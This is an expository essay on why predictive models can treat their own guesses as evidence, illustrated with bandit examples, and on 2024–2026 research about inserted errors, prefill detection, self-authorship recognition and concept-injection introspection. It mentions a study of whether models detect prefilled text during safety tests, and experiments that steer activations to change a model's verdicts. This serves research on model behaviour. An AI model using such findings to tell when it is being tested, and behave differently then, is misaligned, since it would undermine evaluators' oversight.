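$$P(\theta\mid x_1,do(x_2),x_3)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2)$$

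An ordinary predictor would also include $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, as though the person had written the second word too.

The model's word still appears in the last factor because the person may be replying to it. In an imagined conversation at the start of the paper, a customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and the assistant says cheeseburgers. The customer says no, it's tacos, but when he asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers. The first "cheeseburgers" was a guess, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the menu. The customer's "no" is evidence, but we can't interpret it without knowing what he was replying to.

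*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell" at random. In human writing, someone who names an author usually knows who it is. The model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were the author, with more confidence than the guess deserved.

### One pull of a slot machine

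The expert in the prize-or-frog game never errs. *Shaking the foundations* also uses a noisier game, a slot machine with five arms (a multi-armed bandit). The best arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator has to play as the expert would without knowing which arm is best.

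At the start, each arm has a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

| | Arm 3 is best | Another arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that arm 3 then pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Product without the expert's pull | 0.05 | 0.60 |

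The probability that arm 3 is best is 0.03/0.09, or about 0.33, if the imitator's pull counts as evidence, and 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077, if it counts as an intervention. An unrewarded pull should lower our estimate of an arm, but conditioning on the pull raises it. Before the pull, the imitator had a 20 per cent probability of choosing arm 3. After the unrewarded pull, this rises to 27 per cent with conditioning and falls to 14 per cent with intervention.

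The error also accumulates. With conditioning, each pull of arm 3 raises its odds against any other given arm, whether or not the pull is rewarded. An unrewarded pull doubles the odds, because the pull multiplies them by six and the failure only divides them by three. A rewarded pull multiplies them by 18.

The paper shows three runs of twenty pulls for each method, and arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. With conditioning, one run settled on arm 1, another mostly pulled arm 2, and the third pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards from it. With intervention, all three runs tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

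Six runs can only illustrate the difference, and some of these are suspiciously repetitive. The expert never pulls any arm with a probability above 0.6, so the imitator shouldn't either. Yet in one run the imitator pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which should happen at most about once in 10,000 tries. The reason to expect an imitator that conditions on its own pulls to get stuck comes from the formulas, not the printed runs.

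### When the argument has no force

Delusions arise only when something relevant is hidden. If an entry has already described a sunny morning, it stays sunny after the word "umbrella". *Shaking the foundations* acknowledges that in many practical settings the observations identify the task clearly enough to make the effect negligible. It expects delusions mainly when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more observations.

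In the bandit, an imitator's recovery from a wrong guess depends on how informative the rewards are compared with the expert's choices. The expert prefers the best arm to any other by six to one, but a reward favours it by only three to one, so an imitator that conditions on its own choices and has settled on a wrong arm will tend to stay there. If the expert's preference were weaker than three to one, the rewards would eventually outweigh those choices, even with conditioning. The better the expert whose behaviour the model learned, the more informative the observations must be to correct the model's own guesses.

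The argument also does not apply when the model samples the rewards as well as the pulls. After a pull of arm 3, the model continues as though arm 3 were best with probability 0.6, and after a pull of any other arm this probability is 0.1. It samples arm 3 a fifth of the time, so the probability that arm 3 is best averages 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as at the start. It then samples a reward with probability 0.55, which is how often the expert gets one. If the simulation is long enough, each run settles on one arm as the best, and each arm is the one settled on in a fifth of the runs. No real machine is involved, so the model cannot be wrong about one, and its output is a correct sample of the expert's records.

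The error arises when a real machine responds. It will reward the imitator's first pull 35 per cent of the time, not the 55 per cent the model predicts, and the model will update on the result from 0.6 when it should update from 0.2. Similarly, a language model can write a story in which Maxwell is the author of a paper without any inconsistency. The guess becomes an error when a reader takes it as a statement about a real paper, or when the model has to interpret a user's reply or a search result that contradicts it.

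Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, made a similar point using the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data, then uses it to simulate more. She would never use the simulated data to refine her estimates, because they only reflect what she already believes. Now suppose the source of the original data receives her simulated data and produces new data that depend on them. She needs the simulated data to interpret the new data, but when she updates her estimates, she must still leave out the probability that her model gave to the simulated data.

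### An earlier rule for acting under uncertainty

Ortega and Braun were trying to build a controller for an environment that its designer can't identify in advance. The designer has a list of possible environments and a good policy for each, and wants a single controller that stays as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the policy for whichever environment is real.

If the controller's actions count as ordinary data, the best solution is to mix the policies, giving more weight to those that made the controller's past actions likely. The controller then reinforces whatever it happened to do. If the actions count as interventions, the weight of environment $m$ depends only on how well it predicted the observations:

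$$v_m\propto P(m)\prod_{\tau}P(o_\tau\mid m,\text{history},a_\tau)$$

They call the result the Bayesian control rule. The controller draws one environment at random according to these weights, takes the action given by that environment's policy, and updates the weights after the next observation. *Shaking the foundations* identifies this as Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems like the slot machine. After the unrewarded pull, the controller would draw the environment in which arm 3 is best with probability 0.077.

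*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) gives conditions under which the controller ends up following the right policy. Its boundedness condition is related to ergodicity, which roughly requires that early events don't make parts of the environment permanently unreachable. Its consistency condition requires any two environments the controller can't tell apart to have the same policy. Without it, the controller could keep choosing between two policies forever, with no evidence favoring either.

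### Training a model to discount its own choices

The Bayesian control rule needs an explicit list of environments, and a network trained on text has no such list. *Shaking the foundations* therefore proposes a training procedure that requires many practice tasks and an expert who knows the hidden fact in each one.

When the next step is an observation, the model predicts it, and training raises the probability the model gives to what actually happened. The paper calls this factual teaching. When the next step is an action, the model predicts the expert's action, samples its own action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert then says what he would have done, and training raises the model's probability for that action. The task continues from the model's action, not the expert's. The paper calls this counterfactual teaching because the model learns from an action that nobody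 carried out.

We can check the result with the slot machine. The model pulls arms without knowing which is best, so arm 3 is the best arm on one in thirteen of the practice machines where the model pulled it and got nothing. The expert names arm 3 with probability 0.6 when it is best and 0.1 when it is not. The model therefore learns to give arm 3 a probability of about 14 per cent, the correct figure for an intervention. The paper proves the general result for a model flexible enough to represent the right answer. The proof works because the model's own actions have the same probability whatever the hidden fact is, so their factor cancels.

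The established method DAgger also asks an expert to correct a student in the situations the student reaches. DAgger addresses mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and it becomes less necessary as the student gets better at predicting the expert. But the bias from a hidden fact remains even if the student predicts the expert perfectly.

The procedure has a further drawback in conversation, because nobody knows in advance which words the user will write and which the model will write. The model therefore has to learn what every token implies in both cases. Three tokens with two possible values each give 8 possible histories, but 64 if we also record whether each token was an intervention. The markers that separate turns in a chat could indicate to the network which case applies, much like the switch that recorded whether a program had forced a word or left it to the sampler.

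Developers pretrain language models on recorded text, which can't supply the counterfactual signal. Suppose a record shows an expert pulling arm 2, but the model in training samples arm 3. The record doesn't show what arm 3 would have paid on that machine, or what the expert would have done next. We can't substitute another record that begins with arm 3, because it may come from a machine with a different best arm. More data wouldn't help, because even in a collection that contained every possible sequence, the experts' hidden knowledge would have influenced all their actions. The model needs assumptions about what is hidden, and the paper leaves open how to build them into training.

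Douglas and colleagues avoid the need for an expert by letting the model act and then training it on the results. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game. They first trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the code. The experts only flipped switches to the correct position, so the network learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too. They then had the network play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on those games.

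After retraining, the delusion measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true chance that the lock was open and the network's prediction, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still couldn't determine the five changing switches. A network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. The network had learned most of what it needed to play from the demonstrations, and the retraining corrected its predictions about its own moves.

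They also describe an error in which the hidden fact is the author's skill. In a three-round game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among random players, an opening diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. If we train a model on random play and ask it for winning games, it will open with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it opened with a diamond, the same request would lead it to play two more diamonds and win. It opens too cautiously because it chooses as though a random player would make the remaining moves.

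Retraining on the model's own games also corrects this, at least in the limit. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small network's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

### Tests on language models

A direct test of the argument would give a language model a task with a hidden fact, such as the slot machine, let it guess, and see how it responds to an observation from outside. After an unrewarded pull of arm 3, a model that conditions on its own pull should choose arm 3 again 27 per cent of the time, while a model that treats the pull as an intervention should do so 14 per cent of the time. Few tests like this exist. Douglas and colleagues used small networks trained on games, and named full-scale language models as a next step. Most experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026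 measured how inserting a word, a sentence or a wrong answer affects the later text.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted a single token, "Yes" or "No", as the model's answer to one question and measured how this changed its answer to the other. The model was instructed to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, so an earlier answer would be evidence about that person's opinions.

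In the three base models, "Yes" to one question made "Yes" to the other more likely in 63, 74 and 93 per cent of pairs. In versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, the shares were 44, 52 and 48 per cent. In some pairs, "Yes" to one question can reasonably make "Yes" to the other less likely, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. Such pairs can't explain why the shares fell, because the same pairs were used before and after the training.

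For one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share was 12 per cent with the survey instructions and 81 per cent with instructions to act as a helpful assistant. An answer's value as evidence about chess shouldn't reverse when the instructions change. Armstrong also found that removing one direction, shared across all the subjects, from the network's internal numbers eliminated at least 83 per cent of the effect in each of the 22 models. This direction partly reflects a general tendency to answer yes or no. So an earlier answer does have an influence, but after instruction tuning that influence isn't simply an inference about the subject or the respondent.

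*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a result closer to what Bayes' rule would predict, which is that the same evidence should change a confident guess less often than a doubtful one. The experiment interrupted models while they were reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that a second look, which had not actually happened, showed the model's second choice to be correct. In the 201 cases analysed, the model came to prefer the inserted move every time when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. Comparison with a control sentence of similar form that named no move suggests that the effect came mainly from what the inserted sentence claimed.

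In human writing, mistakes are evidence about the author, since somebody who has got several sums wrong will probably get more wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model also makes more mistakes when its earlier answers contain them. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured how often the models added correctly on turn 100, whether or not the previous total was right.

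The more errors Sinha and colleagues inserted into the history, the less accurate the models became. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when the history contained errors. They were almost perfect after an error-free history, so the length of the text wasn't the problem. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

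Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in *Pigeonholing* when they placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns or had the user suggest them. Performance fell by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding across models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell by at least another 14 per cent when the wrong answer appeared five times instead of once. This resembles the imitator at the slot machine, which treats each repetition of its own choice as new evidence.

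Simple copying could also explain the result, and other evidence supports this explanation. Nam and colleagues found that even a correct example made models explore fewer alternative solutions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the text reduced performance by 10 to 20 per cent. The models' new errors were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. The effect persisted when the model received outside feedback, and even when it correctly recognised that the attempt was wrong. If the model had merely taken the attempt as evidence for its answer, recognising the failure should have removed the effect.

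In most of these tasks, the text contains the numbers to add or the problem to solve, so the argument in *Shaking the foundations* doesn't predict an error about them. The only hidden fact is what sort of author is writing. These experiments show that inserted mistakes affect later text, but they don't show that a model treats its own guess as evidence about the world.

Models also recover from inserted mistakes fairly often. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had the model continue. According to an AI judge, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 per cent of cases, corrected the error explicitly in 27 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. A simpler rule-based classification found that the error carried through in 43 per cent of cases, so the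 measured rate depends heavily on the classification method.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, but success rates still fell by an average of 78 per cent in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42 per cent in larger ones. The 42 per cent figure excludes DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason at length and recovered much better than the other models.

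Sinha and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. With their reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks successfully rather than to produce the most likely continuation, which would fit Douglas and colleagues' argument that training a model on its own actions reduces delusions. But the software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. The models may therefore have stayed accurate because they ignored those answers, in which case the result doesn't show what they would have inferred from them.

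Nam and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, placing artificial errors in the conversation and rewarding models for reaching the right answer anyway. This improved performance after bad contexts by 43 to 60 per cent compared with the same training without the errors. As in counterfactual teaching, the wrong answer stays in the text while the training signal comes from the right one. A program can supply that signal for a mathematics problem by checking the answer, but for a hidden fact, someone has to know the fact or the model has to act to find it out.

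## Do trained models respond differently to words they wrote and words inserted for them?

A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so a word has the same effect on what follows whether the sampler drew it or someone typed it. The network stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but those results also depend only on the tokens. A model can therefore respond differently to inserted words only if the text itself contains evidence of where they came from.

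Trained models often respond differently to inserted words, because an unlikely word can be evidence of an edit. Suppose an editor inserts a word into one diary entry in ten, choosing at random from a list of 1,000. After "It was rainy. I left home with my", the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.5, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an "umbrella" there was inserted is about 1 in 4,500. If the word is "piano", which the model writes there once in 100,000 entries, the chance of an edit is 92 per cent. In the other 8 per cent of cases, the model wrote "piano" itself. The text doesn't show which of these entries were edited, so the model responds to its own "piano" the same way it responds to an inserted one.

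Post-training may make models better at using such clues. In pretraining, a network's predictions never become part of its input. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's turns, and often rewards answers for being good instead of likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests that a network trained this way could benefit from recognising text that it is producing, for example by committing to a plan and following it with less randomness.

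### Entropy on a model's own text

They looked for this in the network's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The surprise of a token $v$ is $-\log p(v)$, and entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's distribution. In the rainy diary entry with the hat, "wet" had a probability of 0.8, and "muddy" and "dry" had 0.1 each. The surprise is 0.22 nats for "wet" and 2.30 nats for each of the others, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. If one token were certain, the entropy would be zero.

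When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat answers, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web pages. But these texts also differ in subject and format, so Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama and four other chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and measured Llama's entropy on each set of answers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers whether the answers were presented as the assistant's turn, the user's turn, or plain text, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

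When each of the five models read all five sets of answers, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This couldn't happen if Llama's answers were simply the easiest for any model to predict. The pattern held when all five models wrote and read as pirates, and when they all wrote and read as scientists. In a separate test, Llama wrote under one of eight personas and read under the same one or a different one. Its entropy was lowest when the two matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

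The effect depends strongly on model size. Across 11 models, it was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The paper's abstract overgeneralizes when it reports that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across all size classes.

The gap also seems to depend on post-training. The pretrained version of Llama showed no gap on the same answers, but the chat version had written them, so the pretrained model wasn't reading its own text. A test with OLMo-3 32B avoids this problem. Its developers released a version from each stage of training, and each version read text it had generated itself. The table compares entropy on that text with entropy on other models' answers.

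| Stage of training | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No gap | No gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning, on tasks a program can check | Lower, by somewhat more | Lower, with the most growth here |

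Each version writes different text, so a stage of training could widen the gap partly by making the answers more uniform. Still, it's unexpected that the gap appears after supervised fine-tuning, because at that stage the network learns from answers it didn't generate. Asvin G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest that training makes the network more confident during the assistant's turn, so the tokens it samples there are less surprising when it processes them as input, and less surprising tokens lead to lower entropy at the next step.

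### One surprising token

They tested the last link in that chain by keeping a text fixed and changing only its final token. The network reads the text and gives a distribution with entropy $H$. The experimenter appends one token, chosen from 20 ranks between the most likely and the unlikely, and measures the entropy $H'$ of the next distribution. If $S$ is the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly follow a straight line:

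$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which measures how much more surprising the token was than the model's draws are on average. In the wet shoes example, it is −0.65 for "wet" and 2.6 for "dry". It averages zero over many draws by the model.

The slope $a$ was similar for Llama in a chat, for Llama reading web pages, and for the pretrained model reading the same web pages. In all three cases, a surprising token raised the next entropy relative to an unsurprising one. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for the web pages and strongly negative in the chat. For example, with an invented slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −0.3, entropy would fall by about 37 per cent after "wet" and by 4 per cent after "dry". With the same slope and an intercept of zero, it would fall by about 7 per cent after "wet" and rise by 26 per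 cent after "dry".

So in a chat, entropy falls even when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. The assistant's role may not fully explain this, because the chat contexts all stopped where the answer begins. Answers often open with formulaic wording, and one token may determine much of what follows.

An unusual word can also raise entropy because it may leave more ways for the sentence to continue. To separate this effect from that of the network's internal representation of surprise, Asvin G. and Lindsey found the pattern in its activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was, then shifted the activations along that pattern without changing the text. Shifting them towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and shifting them towards low surprise reduced it. A shift that merely disrupted the network would be expected to change entropy in the same direction both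 times. Another pattern tracks entropy itself, but steering along its whole range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the output entropy in a chat by only 0.04.

The link between surprise and entropy exists before post-training. When the pretrained model generated text with a sampler that favoured likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text grew longer, whereas entropy stayed about level with ordinary sampling.

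### A topic settled before the first word

Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight requests about foods, sports, philosophers and other subjects. Each request left the specific topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the chat model named fewer different topics than the pretrained model and gave its most common topic more often. If nearly every answer is about the same food, we can predict the food from the request alone.

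They then supplied an opening on a different topic. They took the first few words of the model's own answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", which were "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its answer to the open request. Over the next 300 or so tokens, the chat model's entropy was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis. This happened for all eight topics. The pretrained model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a topic that it had left open. (One sentence in the body of the paper gives the opposite direction for the chat model, but the abstract, the figure caption and the discussion all agree that entropy rose.)

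Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the rise as a conflict between the prefill and an intention the network had already stored. They conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. This is true of its typical behaviour, but if the model ever opened its answer to the open request with "Haggis is" on its own, it would continue with exactly the same raised entropy. The prefill makes a rare opening common without changing how the model responds to it.

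### Changing the verdict

The results so far come from the model's probabilities, but Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether its answer had been prefilled. They told it there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They then asked it to answer the question, check its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

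To find out what the verdict depends on, the researchers changed what the network had stored about the question, without changing the visible text. For every token it reads, a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) stores a set of keys and values at each layer. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes in information from their values. The researchers replaced the keys and values of one question with those of its partner, so that when the network processed the tokens after "Think of a food", it used what it had stored for "Describe haggis".

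When the model had been given a haggis opening to the open question, the replacement made the opening look natural. In the five domains where short prefills reliably produced a "prefilled" verdict, the replacement reduced the probability of that verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had instead produced a different food on its own, giving it the stored question about haggis could cause a false "prefilled" verdict. This worked in all eight domains, though in some only when the researchers made the replacement at a particular moment.

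The verdict still changed when they made the switch after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to analyse it. The network must therefore compare the answer with the question at that point, instead of relying on a judgement it had made while writing. They also split the effect of the replacement into the part along the patterns for surprise and entropy and the remainder. The remainder reproduced the whole change in the verdict, while the part along those patterns had no effect. So the process behind the verdict appears to be separate from the one that links surprise to entropy.

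What the network compares is less certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored material as the model's intent, but the keys and values of a question also carry the question's content. If they indicate that the user asked about haggis, the model could judge an answer about pizza to be prefilled because it doesn't fit the question, without consulting any plan. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to change the planned food while leaving the question as it was.

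A model's stated reasons for its verdict may not accurately describe the comparison behind it. In one transcript, Llama correctly said that an answer about a colour had been prefilled, and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. But replacing keys and values changed verdicts without changing the style of the text.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey's earlier *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) came closer to planting an intention without changing the question. A user shows a Claude model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter forces the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically says it was an accident.

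Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the model's internal pattern for "bread" to its activity while it processed the painting sentence, before the forced answer. He found this pattern by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for 100 other words. With the pattern added, the model often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind.

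He ran the test on 50 pairs of sentence and word, at several strengths and depths in the network, and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Planting the matching concept reduced disowning significantly within a certain range of layers, with the strongest effect slightly past the middle of the network. He also planted unrelated concepts to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Planting "bread" later, while the network processed the question about the accident, had no similar effect, so it is unlikely that the model accepted the word simply because the concept of bread was active when it replied. The comparison across models counted only the reduction beyond the better of two baselines, one with an unrelated concept planted and one with none. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, though many of the other models showed some.

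In an ordinary run, the text determines the network's stored activity, so the network could recompute anything it looks up there from the words alone. Planting a concept changes the stored activity but not the text, so the two imply different probabilities for "bread". Since the reply changed with the stored activity, the network must be using that activity at least in part. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism, in which some part of the network measures how well the answer matches what earlier activity predicted.

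The success rate of about 20 per cent often quoted from the same work comes from a different test, in which the experimenter plants a concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Results from that test on other models are mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and found that planting a concept moved their answers towards "yes" about as much for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as for the question about injected thoughts. No model responded significantly more when the question named the planted concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect something odd without reliably identifying it.

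These results weaken the case that models have a general ability to report their internal states, but they are less directly relevant to the finding that models disown a forced word. In that experiment, whether the planted concept matches the forced word affects the response, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain.

### Authorship or unlikeliness?

These experiments may show that post-trained models recognise their own writing, or that they respond to unlikely or unfamiliar text and their own writing happens to be neither. One way to test this is with a passage by someone else to which the model assigns the same probability as its own writing. The model's entropy should be higher on the other writer's passage if it recognises authorship by style or some other mark, but similar on both if it responds only to how unlikely the text is. The two explanations also make different predictions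 about text that the model generated with an unusually random sampler, because that text is the model's own but contains many unlikely tokens.

Most of the entropy results fit the second reading at least as well as the first. A model has usually given its own tokens a high probability, and steering along the surprise pattern is enough to change entropy. But Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute only part of the effect to surprise, and they didn't compare passages matched for surprise. To them, the extra drop for the default assistant persona suggests that familiarity (how much the network was trained on that kind of text) also matters.

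When Llama3-8b-Instruct judges whether it wrote a text, it seems to make little use of how surprising the text is. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compared the model's judgements with perplexity, a measure that rises with the average surprise of a text. The model's own texts had much lower perplexity than human ones in all four datasets, so perplexity would have been a good clue. Yet its correlation with the model's judgements never exceeded 0.16 and was often in the wrong direction. In most cases, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone. According to Asvin G. and Lindsey, the same work found an internal direction along which researchers can steer the model to claim or deny authorship. They suggest that this fits their own finding of two processes, in which surprise affects the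 entropy but not the stated verdict.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. The model claimed authorship of its own text with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. One of the best predictors of its judgements was how much lower its entropy was on a text than the default assistant's would be. The paper proposes that the model in effect compares two hypotheses, that it wrote the text or that someone else did. The evidence is correlational, so both the entropy difference and the judgement could depend on a third feature, such as style.

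A high rate of claimed authorship is weak evidence unless we also know how often the model claims text it didn't write, because a model that claimed everything would score 100 per cent. A model that always denies authorship can also score well. It would have been right 90 per cent of the time in *Know Thyself?* (2025), where ten models each judged texts from all ten. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues asked ten models to pick out their own answers from a set of alternatives and found no consistent ability to do so. The models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best.

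One way to separate style from content is to have the model rewrite the inserted text in its own wording and tone, keeping the argument, direction and approximate length. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this method in studying whether models detect prefills during safety tests. A model that detects insertions only by their style should miss the rewritten ones, whereas rewriting should make much less difference if the model detects that the argument isn't one it would make.

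### Is a recognised word an intervention?

Even a model that recognizes its own words perfectly treats them as interventions only if it also stops using them as evidence about hidden facts. Entropy doesn't measure whether it has stopped. In the game with the prize and the frog, a model that wrongly treats its own choice as the expert's predicts the prize with certainty, so its entropy is zero. A model that treats the choice as an intervention gives the prize and the frog a probability of one half each, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. A drop in entropy after a model's own words could therefore be a sign of self-delusion.

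This confidence could also be harmless. Most of the entropy in these experiments concerns what the assistant will write next, and a model can be justifiably confident about that because it has settled on an answer. The confidence becomes an error only when it extends to things the model doesn't control, such as what a search will return. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test settings in which the model's own words alternate with search results or files, and the models they used were much less capable than the best ones.

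A model that disowns the word comes closer to treating it as an intervention. By calling "bread" an accident, the model in effect denies that the word is evidence of what the sentence brought to mind. But the user had suggested an accident in the question, and the experiment measured only the reply. It didn't test whether the model would go on to ignore the word without being asked.

The clue in that case is the word's low probability, which doesn't help with the guesses that cause self-delusion. At the start of the slot-machine game, the expert pulls each arm a fifth of the time, averaged over all machines, so a well-trained imitator gives each arm a probability of 0.2. A pull of arm 3 has the same probability whether the expert or the imitator made it. The imitator can distinguish its own pulls from the expert's only if something else in the text marks them, such as the turn labels in a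 chat.

The entropy results show that post-trained models respond to those labels. A simple test of whether they use the labels to discount their own guesses would compare two transcripts of the same unrewarded pull of arm 3, one with the pull in the assistant's turn and one with it attributed to the expert. A model that discounts its own guesses should be more likely to choose arm 3 again after the expert's pull than after its own.

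## How does one measure whether a reasoning step caused the answer?

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before going back over a step, and sometimes they find a mistake. The word can make a right answer more likely and still appear mostly in reasoning that ends in a wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is partway through a problem and its reasoning so far is either sound or flawed:

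| Reasoning so far | Share of runs | "Wait" comes next | Right answer with "Wait" | Right answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 10% | 88% | 90% |
| Flawed | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

In 1,000 runs, the model writes "Wait" in 80 of the 800 sound runs and 120 of the 200 flawed ones. Of the 200 runs with "Wait", about 118 (80 × 0.88 + 120 × 0.40) end in the right answer, or 59 per cent. The other 720 sound runs and 80 flawed runs produce 656 right answers (720 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.10), or 82 per cent. Comparing these two groups makes "Wait" look harmful.

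If we force "Wait" in every run, the mix stays at 800 runs with sound reasoning and 200 with flawed reasoning. Then 800 × 0.88 + 200 × 0.40 = 784 runs are right, or 78.4 per cent. If we prevent it in every run, 800 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.10 = 740 are right, or 74 per cent. Forcing the word instead of preventing it therefore raises accuracy by 4.4 percentage points overall. It lowers accuracy by two points when the reasoning is sound and raises it by 30 when the reasoning is flawed.

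We can also calculate the word's effect in just the 200 runs where the model chose to write it. Without it, 80 × 0.90 + 120 × 0.10 = 84 of them would be right on average, or 42 per cent, so the word adds 17 points. The effect is larger in these runs because the model mostly writes "Wait" when something has gone wrong.

A similar association appears in real reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models. Another model labelled each passage as progress or as review of earlier work. For most models, traces with more review were less likely to end in a correct answer than other traces for the same question, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in mathematics. Comparing traces for the same question controls for its difficulty, but not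 for whether a trace has already gone wrong, which is the confounder in the example.

A better predictor was the share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned, and Feng and colleagues tested whether these branches cause errors. First, they generated 64 traces per problem and selected the one with the smallest share, which raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent on a mathematics competition. This doesn't establish causation, although they present it as causal evidence, because selection would work just as well if abandoned branches were only a symptom of whatever caused the errors. Second, they intervened by cutting the failed branches out of incorrect traces, and accuracy rose substantially.

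In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined a network's internal states just before it wrote "wait". They found a small set of features that raise or lower the word's probability. Many of these features also influence what comes next, such as starting again, recalling a fact or double-checking. The word and the reasoning after it therefore have common causes. The network computes these features from the prefix, so holding the prefix fixed also holds them fixed.

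### What resampling estimates

To measure the effect of one step, researchers keep the prefix fixed and sample many rollouts with the step and many without it. If $h$ is the prefix, $a$ the step and $r$ the event that the answer is right, they estimate

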